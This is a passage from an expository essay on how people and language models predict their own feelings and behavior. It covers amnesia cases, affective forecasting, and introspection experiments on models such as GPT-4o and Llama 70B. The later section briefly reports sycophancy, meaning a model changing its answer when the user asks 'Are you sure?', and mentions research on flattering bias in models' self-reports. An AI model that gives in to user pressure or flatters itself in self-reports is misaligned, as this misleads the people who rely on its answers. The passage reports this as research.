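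The proposal is partly based on D.B., a 79-year-old man who became profoundly amnesic after a cardiac arrest. *A Social–Cognitive Neuroscience Analysis of the Self* (Klein, Rozendal and Cosmides, 2002) reports that he couldn't recall anything he had ever done and had also lost some of his general knowledge. He rated himself twice, and the two sets of ratings still correlated at 0.69. His self-ratings also correlated with his daughter's ratings of him at 0.64, but his ratings of her did not correlate significantly with her ratings of herself.

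The contrast makes it unlikely that D.B. relied on a generic theory of agents, since general knowledge of people should have helped him describe his daughter about as well as himself. Klein and colleagues explain the contrast by proposing that people store knowledge of their own traits separately, in a form that resists brain damage. Juskenaite and colleagues reply that D.B. may have relied on simulation rather than stored knowledge, because he could simulate his own reactions but not his daughter's.

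K.C.'s accurate ratings fit both explanations. Tulving thought K.C. had slowly learned new facts about himself, and he had more than ten years to do so, but a simulation would also have revealed his new personality. Juskenaite and colleagues propose testing patients soon after a personality change, before they can have learned about it. They knew of no study that had done this.

Some patients describe themselves as they used to be, which is harder to explain by simulation. The self-ratings of K.R., a woman with Alzheimer's disease, contradicted how her daughter and caregiver saw her at the time but matched her family's account of her earlier personality. If she had imagined situations and noted her present inclinations, her answers should have reflected her present character. An old summary that she could no longer update would produce this mistake. *Who Are You?* reports a similar pattern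 in seven people with severe amnesia for new events. Their self-ratings stayed stable over a year but differed from their caregivers' ratings, and the gap shrank when the caregivers rated them retrospectively.

### Feelings over an hour and over a year

Michael Robinson and Gerald Clore (2002) proposed that healthy people switch between the two kinds of memory depending on the question. They asked people how much they had felt various emotions over periods ranging from the present moment to several years, and timed the answers.

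People took longer to answer as the period they were asked about grew, up to about the last few weeks. Recalling episodes and combining them would explain this, because a longer period contains more episodes. Beyond a few weeks, answer times stayed level or fell, and people reported on the last few years about as quickly as on the last few months. Robinson and Clore concluded that when there is too much to recall, people stop searching and consult a general belief such as "I'm a happy person", which takes the same time whatever the period.

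A larger study did not find a clear switch. Walentynowicz, Schneider and Stone (2018), in *The effects of time frames on self-report*, asked 469 adults about six emotions, pain and stress over exact periods such as "last 3 days" and "last 6 months". Answers generally took longer as the period grew, and the rise leveled off clearly only for sadness and anger, so people may keep trying to recall episodes even for a whole year. The difference from earlier studies could also be due to wording, since those studies used vague periods such as "last few weeks", which may have led people to give general answers.

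There is other evidence that general beliefs enter into such reports, whether or not there is a sharp switch. *Belief and Feeling in Self-reports of Emotion* (Robinson and Barrett, 2009) reports three small studies that compared each person's quick and slow answers. When people reported on long periods, their quick answers agreed more closely with their overall self-esteem than their slow answers did. This pattern didn't appear when they reported how they felt right now. Walentynowicz and colleagues also found that people rated themselves as less sad "in general" than over the last year, by about half a point on a five-point scale, so a general belief about oneself is evidently more than an average of the past year's memories.

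### Where summaries come from

Daryl Bem argued in his self-perception theory that when people's inner feelings are weak or unclear, they learn their own attitudes as an outsider would, by watching what they do and when they do it. For example, someone who notices that she always eats brown bread may conclude that she likes it.

If Ana learned in this way that she is cautious, the summary gives her little privileged access. She has seen far more of her behavior than her neighbor has, but a companion who had watched every bet could have formed the same summary. We would expect W.J. and her boyfriend to agree, as they did, if both had drawn on the same behavior.

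People can also misread the causes of their own behavior. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The shoppers chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. None mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers suggested it, nearly all denied it. Nisbett and Wilson argued that when people are asked why they did something, they often give whatever cause seems plausible in their culture, and that an observer who knows the same culture would give the same cause.

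Such an explanation applies a generic agent theory to oneself. A shopper who decides she chose the stockings for their quality may then store "I have an eye for quality", though her choice gave her no evidence for it. But Nisbett and Wilson mostly studied explanations, and a person can know what she usually does without knowing why. Their findings therefore cast more doubt on a summary like "I choose carefully" than on one like "I seldom gamble".

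Stereotypes can enter a self-description in a similar way. Robinson and Barrett describe research in which men's and women's reports of emotion differed more when they described their general character, their past or a hypothetical situation than when they described how they felt at that moment. The usual explanation is that women believe women are more emotional, and rely on this belief when they have no current feeling to report. Most people also want to think well of themselves. Juskenaite and colleagues note that people tend to remember favorable information about themselves better than unfavorable, so they may be summarizing a biased sample of their experiences.

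Even an accurate summary becomes outdated when a person changes. Suppose Ana, who has taken six bets out of twenty, starts accepting every bet. After ten more, her tally is 16 out of 30, or 0.53, even though she now accepts every time. A summary based on more experience takes longer to reflect a change.

### From a trait to a single choice

The trait experiments and the amnesia cases are about self-description. Klein's students and the amnesia patients decided whether adjectives fit them. The researchers judged the patients' accuracy mainly by whether relatives or caregivers agreed with their ratings, and no one checked the ratings against what the patients did in a particular situation. Robinson and Clore asked people about past feelings, and Nisbett and Wilson asked about past choices.

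The findings on hypothetical emotions come closest to self-prediction, since they suggest that people draw on general beliefs when they say how they would feel in an imagined situation. The evidence on exceptions suggests how a trait summary might help someone predict a single choice. A person who recalls both that she is usually polite and that she was once rude to a traffic warden could predict that she might be rude again if she gets another parking ticket. But none of the priming experiments asked anyone to make such a prediction.

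A summary can also be right most of the time without distinguishing one situation from another. Ana took six of twenty bets, so she could have answered no to every question about them and been right 14 times, or 70 percent of the time, but she would have been wrong about every bet she took.

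## Where forecasts of one's own feelings and choices go wrong

Affective forecasting is the prediction of one's own future emotions. In a typical study, people predict how they will feel after an event, and researchers ask how they actually feel once it has happened. People often choose between options by predicting how each would make them feel, so a wrong forecast can lead to a choice they regret.

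### The impact bias

Elizabeth Dunn and colleagues asked students to predict how happy they would be in a dormitory they liked and in one they disliked. The college then assigned the dormitories at random. Over the next two years, students in desirable dormitories were less happy than they had predicted, and students in undesirable ones were happier than they had predicted (described in Crawford and Marsh, 2023, *Time heals all wounds?*).

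An exam study in *Accuracy and Artifact* (Levine, Lench and colleagues, 2012) shows how large such errors can be. Two weeks before a midterm, psychology students predicted how happy they would feel in general, on a scale from 1 to 9, if their grade was lower than they expected, as expected, or higher. A few days after getting their grades, they rated how happy they were in general.

| Grade received | Students | Predicted happiness | Reported happiness |
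|---|---|---|---|
| Lower than expected | 72 | 4.42 | 6.36 |
| As expected | 11 | 7.81 | 6.45 |
| Higher than expected | 11 | 8.27 | 6.55 |

The forecasts in the top and bottom rows differ by 3.85 points, but the students' later moods differ by only 0.19. This is an example of the impact bias, the tendency to overestimate how strongly, or for how long, an event will affect one's feelings. Wilson and Gilbert (2005) list other cases, including people who overestimated how unhappy they would be two months after a breakup and professors who overestimated how unhappy they would be five years after being denied tenure.

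Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues (1998), in *Immune Neglect*, proposed one cause of mistaken forecasts. People have mental processes that soften bad experiences, such as finding reasons why a lost job wasn't worth having, but they leave these processes out of their forecasts because they are mostly unaware of them.

### How an imagined event differs from the real one

In 2007 Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson explained how simulation could produce errors like these. On their account, a person asked about a colonoscopy imagines the procedure, becomes anxious, and uses that anxiety to predict how she will feel on the day.

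We can write her feeling as h(e, c), where e is the event as she imagines or perceives it, and c is everything else that affects her at the time, such as hunger or the weather. Her forecast is h(e₁, c₁), and her later feeling is h(e₂, c₂). The forecast is reliable if the imagined event affects her as the real one will and her present circumstances affect her as her later ones will. Gilbert and Wilson describe four ways these conditions can fail.

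People imagine a future event using memories that come to mind easily, so the event they imagine may not be typical. When people who have missed trains imagine missing another, they tend to remember their worst experience and overestimate how bad the next one will be.

People also reduce an event to its essentials. Someone imagining a night at the theater pictures the actors but not the search for parking. This affects predicted choices as well as feelings. In one experiment, people predicted whether they would go to an interesting lecture in an inconvenient place or a boring one nearby. They picked the interesting lecture when the lectures were a year away, but the nearby one when they were the next day.

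Simulations also end too early. People who imagine becoming paraplegic usually picture the first day, so they miss the later period in which they would adapt, along with whatever would speed up or slow down that adaptation. In a library, researchers handed students a card with a $1 coin attached. Some cards included the questions "Who are we?" and "Why do we do this?", which made the gift seem explained. Twenty minutes later, students with those cards were in a worse mood than the others, apparently because people get used to an event faster once they understand it. Students who only imagined receiving a card predicted that the one with the questions would leave them in a better mood.

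Finally, the imagined event lacks its future context. The forecaster's present circumstances influence her reaction, and she doesn't correct for them.

### Choosing for a later appetite

The clearest examples of missing context involve hunger. Hungry people wrongly expect that they will enjoy spaghetti for breakfast the next day, and people who have just eaten wrongly expect that they won't enjoy it for dinner the next day. Similarly, people who have just exercised overestimate how much they will enjoy drinking water the next day, compared with people who are about to exercise.

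In a 1998 experiment, Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen asked office workers in Amsterdam to choose a healthy or an unhealthy snack to receive a week later. The snack would arrive either at a time of day when people are usually hungry or at a time when they are usually full. The workers sensibly chose more unhealthy snacks for the hungry time. But their hunger when they chose also affected their choices, although it had nothing to do with how hungry they would be a week later. When the researchers returned with the snacks and let the workers choose again, many who had picked a healthy snack switched to an unhealthy one.

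If the workers simulated their later choice, they used roughly the right policy but assumed the wrong appetite. Similarly, the students who priced a mug before owning it may have left out the attachment they would later feel to it.

### Beliefs about how feelings fade

A person can also forecast her feelings from a general belief, such as "I get over things quickly," and the belief may be false. Crawford and Marsh studied people's beliefs about how emotions fade. In their first experiments, they told participants how pleasant or unpleasant events such as a breakup or a new job felt at first, then asked how each would feel after a week, a month and a year. Because the researchers supplied the starting intensity, participants only had to judge the fading.

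Diary studies have consistently found that bad feelings about an event fade faster and more completely than good ones, with the difference appearing within 12 hours. People expected bad feelings to fade more in the long term, but they expected good feelings to fade more in the short term. Someone who relies on the belief that bad feelings last longer than good ones will therefore overestimate how long a setback will hurt.

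Experience doesn't reliably correct such beliefs. Crawford and Marsh describe a study in which people expected their disappointment at failing a driving test to decline steadily and greatly underestimated how fast it would fade. In another study, people who had failed before were no better at predicting how they would feel about failing again.

People also hold beliefs about how they differ from others. When the psychologist Eric Igou asked students to imagine getting a bad grade, they expected to recover sooner than another student would. But they expected the pleasure of a good grade to last about as long for themselves as for others. Their prediction about the bad grade combines a general theory of how people react to failure with a more flattering belief about themselves.

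### A stranger's report

If imagination and general beliefs both mislead, a person might do better by asking someone who has already had the experience. Daniel Gilbert and three colleagues tested this in *The surprising power of neighborly advice* (2009). Female students predicted how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date with a particular man. According to *Time*, some women saw the man's photograph and a profile giving facts such as his height, hometown and favorite movie, while the others saw only another woman's rating, from 1 to 100, of her own date with him.

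The women who saw only the rating made predictions with about half the error, according to National Geographic's *To predict what will make you happy, ask a stranger*. A second experiment, in which 88 students predicted how they would feel about a peer's evaluation of them, had a similar result. Yet three-quarters of the women in the dating experiment thought the photograph and profile would have led to a more accurate forecast of the date they had just been on.

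In *Predicting what we will like*, Eggleston, Wilson and colleagues (2015) attribute this preference to a commonsense theory that a description of something is more useful than another person's reaction to it. People also assume a friend's reaction is more useful than a stranger's, but the researchers found that a stranger's can be just as useful.

This comparison resembles cross-prediction, but the stranger had evidence that the forecaster lacked. She had been on the date, and her rating reflected how the man behaved during it, which no photograph could show. The experiment therefore shows that people can overvalue their own judgment when another person's experience would be more informative, but not that outsiders know people better than those people know themselves. The method also works only if people react alike, so a stranger's rating would be less useful for an experience that divides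 people sharply, such as a very loud concert.

### Predicting one's own generosity

People also mispredict what they will do. In 2000 Nicholas Epley and David Dunning reported a study of a charity flower sale at Cornell University. About five weeks before the sale, 83 percent of the students surveyed predicted they would buy at least one daffodil, and the students estimated that 56 percent of their peers would. Only 43 percent bought one. In another study, students predicted that they would donate an average of $2.44 of a $5 payment and that others would donate $1.83. They actually donated an average of $1.53.

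In both cases, the students were more accurate about other people than about themselves, partly because they used information about others selectively. When Epley and Dunning showed students what some people had donated, they revised their predictions of other people's gifts but hardly changed their predictions of their own.

In 2006 Epley and Dunning found that self-knowledge has an advantage too. Across four experiments, people's predictions of their own behavior were more biased than peers' predictions of it, but correlated more strongly with what each person did. By "bias" they meant the average error, and they called the ability to tell people apart "discrimination". Suppose three students donate $0, $1 and $2, and each had predicted a gift $2 larger than the one she made. Their predictions are too high, but they rank the students perfectly. An outsider who predicts $1 for everyone is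 right on average and misses by only 67 cents per student, but can't tell who will give more.

A student may predict that she will make a large donation because she has a stored belief that she is generous, or because she imagines the charity's gratitude vividly and the loss of the money only faintly. Either way, she will overestimate her gift. Researchers have also looked for this flattering bias in language models' self-reports.

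### Did people misunderstand the question?

Levine and colleagues argued that part of the impact bias comes from how researchers measure it. In most studies, people imagine an event and predict how they will feel "in general" afterward. Later they report how they feel in general, and the researchers don't mention the event. Levine and colleagues suspected that people take the first question to be about the event, so that they predict their feelings about an election, for example, but later report their overall mood.

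To test this, the researchers questioned 394 students before and after the 2008 US presidential election. Some predicted how happy they would be in general if Barack Obama won, and others predicted how happy they would be about his victory. The two kinds of prediction were almost identical. Obama supporters averaged 7.43 and 7.50 on a nine-point scale, and supporters of his opponent, John McCain, averaged 3.01 and 3.06.

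When the students were asked how they felt in general after Obama won, both groups had overestimated their reactions. But when they were asked how they felt about the result, McCain supporters were about as unhappy as they had predicted, and Obama supporters were slightly happier than predicted. In a separate study, at least three-quarters of the students who answered the general question said they had taken it to be about the election.

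A second group in the exam study first predicted how they would feel about their grade and whether it would affect their overall mood, and then made the general forecast. These students no longer took the general question to be about the grade. Among students who did worse than expected, the gap between predicted and reported happiness shrank from 1.94 points to 0.63.

Levine and colleagues also combined 84 earlier studies. They expressed the overestimates as effect sizes, which measure a difference relative to how much people's answers vary, with 0.2 counting as small and 0.8 as large. When people reported their feelings after a delay, the effect was 0.80 for general feelings and 0.37 for feelings about the event. When they reported immediately, it was 0.16 for general feelings and close to zero for feelings about the event.

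Wilson and Gilbert disagreed in *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013), arguing that the analysis left out contrary studies, misclassified others, miscoded some results, and included experimental conditions designed to reduce the bias. When they recoded the studies that asked about the event immediately, the effect rose from about zero to 0.50, or 0.35 without the most disputed studies.

They also offered another explanation for the experiments. People who expect an event to affect them strongly may concentrate on it, and so take the general question to be about the event. Wilson and Gilbert already regarded this concentration, called focalism, as a cause of the impact bias. If so, the extra exam questions may have helped by leading students to think less about the grade.

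In their rejoinder, *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive*, Levine, Lench and colleagues (2013) denied claiming that the bias doesn't exist. They objected that Wilson and Gilbert had recoded selected studies without applying the same rules to all of them. Even with the recoding, the effect remained larger for general feelings after a delay. They also checked the focalism explanation against their data. Students who answered the extra exam questions expected to think about their grade as much as the others did, and people who considered the election important were no more likely to misread the question.

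Levine and colleagues ran a new experiment after Wilson and Gilbert objected that two minutes shouldn't count as a delay, since people would still be thinking about the event. They had 94 people read a summary of an article about a child's death and predict how bad they would feel after reading all of it. The predictions averaged 4.92 on a nine-point scale. Other people read the whole article. Those who rated their feelings immediately averaged 4.33, which was not significantly lower than the prediction. Those who first answered questions about the writing averaged 3.41, and those who first watched a neutral two-minute video averaged 2.93.

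People predicted their immediate reaction fairly well, but that reaction faded within minutes. This supports Levine's decision to treat short delays separately, though it also shows how briefly a forecast can stay accurate. The 0.59-point gap in the immediate group may be a real overestimate that the experiment was too small to confirm.

The experiments are more convincing than either side's reading of the earlier studies, because they varied the question and kept the event the same. They show that misunderstanding accounts for part of the impact bias. But the students who answered the clarifying questions still overestimated their disappointment, so some of the bias is real. It is less clear how well people predict the intensity of their feelings about an event, since only seven of the earlier studies included an immediate question about the event.

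The election study may also overstate how well individuals know themselves. Predicted and reported feelings about Obama's victory correlated at 0.89, but this figure combines supporters of both candidates, so anyone who knew whom each student supported could have predicted much of the difference in their feelings. For feelings about the exam grade, the correlation was only 0.31. Levine and colleagues suggest it was low partly because "lower than expected" covered everything from a slight disappointment to a failed exam.

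People can accurately predict how they will feel about an event years later if they have already experienced it. Doré, Meksin and colleagues, in *Highly accurate prediction of emotions surrounding the attacks of September 11, 2001*, followed 202 Americans for ten years after the attacks. At three points, the participants predicted how sad, afraid and angry they would feel about the attacks one, two or seven years later. On a five-point scale, the average forecasts were never off by more than 0.16 points. In 2001 the participants felt about as much fear as anger, but they correctly predicted that they would feel more anger than fear a year later. They could base their predictions on their current reaction, whereas someone imagining a first breakup has no such reaction to start from.

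### Forecasts of ordinary days

Most forecasts concern smaller and more common events than elections and terrorist attacks. In *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life*, Moeck, Grewal and colleagues (2026) had 209 adults predict each evening how they would feel the next day. The participants then rated their feelings on scales from 0 to 100, up to nine times during that day and once in the evening.

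People slightly overestimated both their positive feelings (by 3.3 points) and their negative feelings (by 5.7 points), compared with the ratings they made during the day. People forecasting a whole week overestimated their negative feelings by 16 points.

The size of the error depended on when people reported their feelings. The negative feelings they recalled when looking back on the day in the evening matched the forecast almost exactly. Moeck and colleagues suggest that forecasts and recollections agree because both draw on memory, while ratings made in the moment draw on current experience. This would fit Robinson and Clore's view that people turn to general beliefs about themselves when they aren't reporting a present feeling.

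In a second study, 69 people named the event they were least looking forward to each morning, and in the evening they reported how it had made them feel. They overestimated their negative feelings by 0.16 points on a five-point scale and underestimated their positive feelings by 0.15.

Moeck and colleagues also measured whether forecasts tracked differences between people and between one person's days. People whose usual forecast of positive feelings was 10 points higher than someone else's felt about 8 points better on a typical day. But when a person's forecast for a day was 10 points higher than her usual forecast, she felt only about 2.6 points better than usual. For unpleasant events, however, forecasts tracked differences between one person's events more closely than differences between people.

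We'd expect this if people answer questions about a whole day mostly from a summary of how they usually feel, but simulate a particular event when they have one in mind. But there are simpler explanations. Some people choose high numbers on any scale, which makes their forecasts and ratings agree. Whole days also contain surprises that no method could predict.

### Which errors identify the method?

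An error helps identify how someone made a prediction only if simulation and stored beliefs would have led to different errors. Many of these results don't meet that condition. A student who expects a bad dormitory to make her miserable may have imagined only her first night there, or she may believe that housing matters more to happiness than it does. Gilbert and Wilson attribute the error in the library experiment to a simulation that ended too soon, but students who believe that an explanation makes a gift more enjoyable would make the same error without simulating anything.

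The hunger experiments are the best evidence for simulation. Skipping lunch shouldn't change a stored fact such as "I don't like spaghetti for breakfast", but it may make an imagined breakfast more appealing. Hunger might instead change which facts come to mind. Researchers could test this by asking hungry and full people how much they would enjoy spaghetti for breakfast tomorrow and how much they usually enjoy it in the morning. If hunger changed only the answer about tomorrow, simulation would be the better explanation.

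Crawford and Marsh's experiments are evidence that people hold mistaken theories about how feelings fade. Such stored beliefs are a plausible source of error, but people may not consult them when they forecast their feelings about a real event in their own lives.

Epley and Dunning's results count against a generic agent theory. If students had predicted their own donations by applying their general view of people, learning what others gave should have changed their predictions about themselves as well as about their peers. But the results fit either a flattering self-model or a simulation that leaves out the pain of paying. They also don't establish privileged access, because each student had seen far more of her own behavior than her peers had.

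Some errors may come from both methods at once. *Prototypical prospection* proposes that people tend to imagine a future event as a typical example of its kind. Suppose Ana has a date with an accountant and imagines a dull evening. She has simulated the date, but if she enjoys it, her mistake came from her beliefs about accountants.

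## Evidence that language models simulate their own answers

Researchers can record a language model's answer to a prompt, then ask the model in a separate conversation what it would have answered. They can't do this with Ana, because they would need an exact copy of her to question while they offered her a bet. They can also train a second model on thousands of the first model's answers, which gives an outsider the same evidence. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) did both in *Looking Inward*, using models from OpenAI and Meta. Later studies of self-prediction in language models often extend or dispute these experiments.

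### The second character of an answer

One of their questions gives the model an unfinished sentence, "Near the summits of Mount", and asks what the second character of its response would be. If the model would continue with "Fuji", the correct answer is "u". Here s is the unfinished sentence, π(s) is "Fuji", and f returns the second character.

Binder and colleagues suggest that a model could find the answer in two steps during one forward pass. First it works out the next word, "Fuji", as it would when completing the sentence. Later layers then extract the second character from that word. The model never writes "Fuji", so this would be latent simulation.

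A model asked what it would say could succeed by ignoring the words "suppose you were asked" and completing the sentence. Asking for a property of the response instead makes the second step necessary. Other questions asked whether the response would start with a vowel, whether the next number in a sequence would be even, or whether the model would pick the more wealth-seeking of two options. The researchers also forbade chain of thought, so the model could not simulate its answer in writing.

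Before fine-tuning, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer to each type of question. GPT-4o was right 32.6 percent of the time. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on about 30,000 questions about its own behavior, with the correct answers. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy to 49.4 percent on kinds of prompts it hadn't seen in training. For example, it trained on Wikipedia sentences and lists of countries, and the test included lists of animals. It could have learned from the training questions how to extract a second character, but not which animal it would name after "sheep, lion, cow".

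Part of this gain may have come from the models learning to answer properly. The untrained models refused about half of the questions about hypothetical behavior or answered them in the wrong format, and the researchers counted those replies as errors. Training may also have taught the models to predict their own behavior.

### Giving an outsider the same evidence

Another model could learn about GPT-4o from the same 30,000 examples, so Binder and colleagues used cross-prediction. They trained Llama 70B to predict itself, then trained GPT-4o to predict Llama 70B from the same number and mix of examples. They also swapped the roles, in case one model was better at this kind of question.

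| Model whose behavior is predicted | Accuracy of its own predictions | Accuracy of the other model's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% |

Each model predicted its own behavior better than the other model did. GPT-4o was more capable than Llama 70B, yet it was 17 points worse at predicting Llama 70B's behavior than Llama 70B was. The experiment also slightly favored the model predicting the other one. Training a model to predict itself slightly changes its behavior, and the researchers trained the other model on the changed behavior, which was also the behavior used in the test.

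More training data didn't close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama 70B leveled off at 35.2 percent after about 10,000 examples. GPT-3.5, the weakest model in the study, was only 0.8 points better at predicting itself than another model was at predicting it. Binder and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5 couldn't carry out both steps internally.

Further evidence came from the models' probabilities. Suppose a model asked to name an animal says "cat" 60 percent of the time, "bear" 30 percent and "bat" 10 percent. Asked for the second character of its answer, it should say "a" 70 percent of the time, because both "cat" and "bat" have an "a" there. The researchers sampled each model's answers and predictions 20 times per prompt and measured the average gap between the two sets of probabilities. For Llama 70B on lists of animals, self-prediction training reduced the gap from 23.0 to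 8.7 points. GPT-4o, trained on the same examples, reached only 21.3.

The training examples had given only the most likely answer to each prompt, without its probability. A model that simulates its answer would still have the probabilities, since every forward pass computes them. A stored fact such as "I often say cat" would not explain why the predicted probabilities were right for different lists of animals. But when Llama 70B had to predict which of several options it would choose, it was not clearly better calibrated than the outsider.

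### When the behavior changes

If a model predicts itself by running its policy, changing the policy should change the predictions. Binder and colleagues trained GPT-4o to predict its own behavior, then fine-tuned it on 1,000 answers that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had given to ordinary prompts, none of which were questions about GPT-4o itself. The fine-tuning changed GPT-4o's answers to many other prompts, and the researchers asked it to predict its answers to those. Its predictions matched its new behavior 35.4 percent of the time and its old behavior 21.7 percent of the time.

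A model that had memorized facts about itself during the first round of training should have kept describing its old behavior. The result isn't decisive, because fine-tuning adjusts weights throughout the network and could change stored facts along with behavior. The models also began to lose their ability to predict themselves when fine-tuned on more than 1,000 of Claude's answers.

In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) separated facts about a model's original behavior from its current behavior more cleanly. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to say how its answer would change if one part of the prompt were removed, such as a hint that the answer to a multiple-choice question is A. The training answers described the model's behavior at the start of training, but that behavior shifted slightly during training, so for some test prompts an explanation of the original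 behavior was no longer true of the current model.

In these cases, the model mostly described its current behavior, even though its training examples described its original behavior. It did so 79 percent of the time for the hinted questions, 82 percent for judgments about whether someone in a story had behaved badly, and 63 percent for decisions to refuse a request. This happened only when the researchers also penalized the model for moving too far from its original behavior. Without the penalty, its behavior drifted further, and its explanations fit the original behavior better than the current one.

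In another test, Guo and colleagues trained the model to answer nonsense questions about invented things, but taught it to explain only its answers to ordinary questions. It then explained its answers to the nonsense questions correctly 90.5 percent of the time. A copy given the explanation training but never shown the nonsense questions explained those answers no better than chance.

They also replaced the training explanations with ones describing a different model, Llama-3.1-8B, which agreed with Qwen's own on only 53 percent of the examples. Qwen's accuracy about itself fell from 88 to 69 percent, but its explanations still fit Qwen better than they fit Llama. If it had only been repeating facts from its training, it would have described Llama. This suggests that the explanations depend on the process that produces the answers, and the researchers also found signs that the two share internal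 mechanisms. This dependence develops only after the model trains on some roughly accurate examples. When the researchers made only 60 percent of the training explanations agree with the model's current behavior, it learned to explain neither its old nor its new behavior well.

### Where the advantage disappears

The models in *Looking Inward* failed to predict their own behavior when it involved a long response. They did no better than always guessing the most common answer when predicting the main character's name in a story they would write, the length of a reply, or whether their review of a film would be favorable.

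Latent simulation would explain this failure. The second character of a response is usually in the first token or two, so a single forward pass may be enough to find it. A film review takes a hundred passes or more, each depending on the tokens already chosen, and the model has to predict whether the review would be favorable before running any of them. GPT-4o also did no better than always guessing the most common answer when predicting the third word of its response. That word comes much sooner than the end of a review, but it still depends on two words the model hasn't chosen yet.

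The failures on long responses support simulation only together with the successes on short ones, because a model that couldn't simulate anything would fail on long responses too. The failures also don't show that the models lacked an abstract self-model. A stored fact such as "my film reviews are usually favorable" leads to the same prediction every time, and that is the baseline the models failed to beat.

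The researchers also found no advantage for self-prediction in a test of sycophancy, a model's tendency to give in to the user. After training, Llama 70B could predict whether it would change its answer if the user asked, "Are you sure?" It was right 74.5 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. GPT-4o was slightly better at predicting Llama 70B's behavior, at 76.5 percent. Length can't fully explain the lack of an advantage, because the answers were short. Perhaps a model changes its answer mostly on questions that look difficult, and another model can recognize those just as well. Apparently, what both models learned about Llama 70B's behavior could be learned from examples by either one.

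The training also did not lead to broader self-knowledge. GPT-4o became no better at coordinating its answers with a copy of itself. On a set of tests about a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, its only clear improvement was in predicting its own next tokens, a task very close to its training task, where its score rose from 26 to 41 percent.

Binder and colleagues inferred simulation from this pattern of successes and failures. They did not observe "Fuji" inside a network, and they described the two-step computation as speculation. They suggested that others look for it in models with public weights, such as Llama 70B. Their experiments show that a model can use information about its short answers that an outsider did not learn from 30,000 examples. Simulation is a natural explanation because the model already has a process for producing those answers, but the accuracy scores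 don't show that the model used it.

### What if the outsider were more alike?

Llama 70B and GPT-4o come from different companies and learned from different data. When GPT-4o predicts how Llama 70B would complete a sentence, it is likely to start from its own completion, which is often wrong for Llama. Llama's own completion is right by definition. Llama's advantage over GPT-4o in cross-prediction might therefore measure how different the two models are.

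Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) raised this objection in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* and designed a test based on it. They measured each model's preference between a grammatical sentence and an ungrammatical one in two ways. The direct measure was the difference between the probabilities the model assigned to the two sentences. For the second measure, they asked the model which sentence was better English, or whether a sentence was acceptable, and compared the probabilities of the possible replies. Across many sentence pairs, the correlation between the two measures shows how well a model's replies reflect its own probabilities.

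They then compared one model's replies with another model's probabilities, for every pairing of 21 open models. Some were near twins that differed only in the random numbers used to start their training. If a model has privileged access, its replies should match its own probabilities better than they match a near twin's. If similarity alone explains the match, it should just grow steadily as the models become more alike.

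The results fit the second pattern. Replies matched the probabilities of similar models better than those of dissimilar ones, but pairing a model with itself gave no further improvement. The same was true when models chose between two words to continue a text, even when the text was a random string of words with no correct continuation.

This finding is evidence against privileged access, but less clearly against simulation, because a near twin simulating its own answer would usually reach the same one. The finding is also compatible with the view of Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, who attributed the advantage in self-prediction to a model's learned abstractions in his paper *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. On that reading, Llama 70B could predict its own behavior well because it thinks like Llama 70B, without knowing which model it is.

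In the grammar study, however, the correlation between a model's replies and its own probabilities never exceeded 0.25. This result is harder to reconcile with simulation, because the correlation should have been much higher if the models had answered by using the probabilities they would assign to the sentences.

But the questions gave them little reason to do that. A person asked whether a sentence is good English can answer from what she knows about English, without considering whether she would say it herself. The models may have done something similar. They also weren't trained to predict their own behavior, and such training had made a large difference in *Looking Inward*. Song and colleagues acknowledge that a null result in their setting doesn't rule out introspection in other settings. But they note that Binder's team controlled for similarity between models only by giving both the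 same training examples.

A later study does compare close relatives after training. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained several models to describe what kinds of text activate particular features inside Llama-3.1-8B. Another language model scored the descriptions against reference descriptions from 0 to 100. Llama-3.1-8B scored 76.2 on its own features. Its predecessor, Llama-3-8B, scored 77.0 on the same features, and a version of Llama-3.1-8B that its developer had trained further to follow instructions scored 77.1. Qwen3-8B, an unrelated model of similar size, scored 70.3.

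The close relatives did as well as the model itself, as the similarity objection predicts. But these descriptions concern internal features, not behavior, so they don't settle whether the objection holds for questions like the one about Mount Fuji. To test that, someone would have to repeat Binder's experiment with a near twin as the outsider. If the twin predicted the model's behavior as well as the model did, the advantage in the original experiment would no longer be evidence of private information.

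In their paper on temperature, Song and colleagues accept that Binder's team found evidence of privileged access in larger models, but their own definition of introspection would exclude these predictions, because anyone who can run Llama 70B can give it the unfinished sentence and read the second character of its response. This takes about as much computation as asking for a prediction and is always right. Binder and colleagues concede that, for this reason, their tasks have no practical use.

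### Two answers about edited prompts

In the tests so far, researchers ask a model what it would answer. They can also ask what would have made it answer differently, which is closer to what someone would want to know about a model's mistakes. Two groups ran cross-prediction tests of this kind on Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B and got opposite results.

Li and colleagues used multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "Hint: A". They trained Qwen and Llama to predict whether removing the hint would change Qwen's answer, and what the answer would then be. Qwen got both parts right for 83.4 percent of the questions and Llama for 58.1 percent. Qwen also did better when the researchers scored only whether the answer would change, so its advantage didn't come entirely from knowing which letter it would choose.

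In August 2026, Adam Karvonen and colleagues tested a much wider range of behavior in *Would this change your answer?*. They built an automated system that looks for unexpected behavior in a model's replies, mostly to real users' prompts, then edits the prompts to find the cause. In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B said a short piece of code produces whole numbers from 2 to 9, when the actual range is 2 to 11. It misstated the range in 26 of 30 replies. The names of two variables, "max" and "min", had evidently misled it, because when the system renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 replies.

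The researchers turned such experiments into yes-or-no questions. A model gets a conversation it took part in and must predict whether a particular edit would change the behavior in question. The correct answer is yes if the edit changed the behavior's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and no if it changed it by at most 15. Both models became much better at these questions with training.

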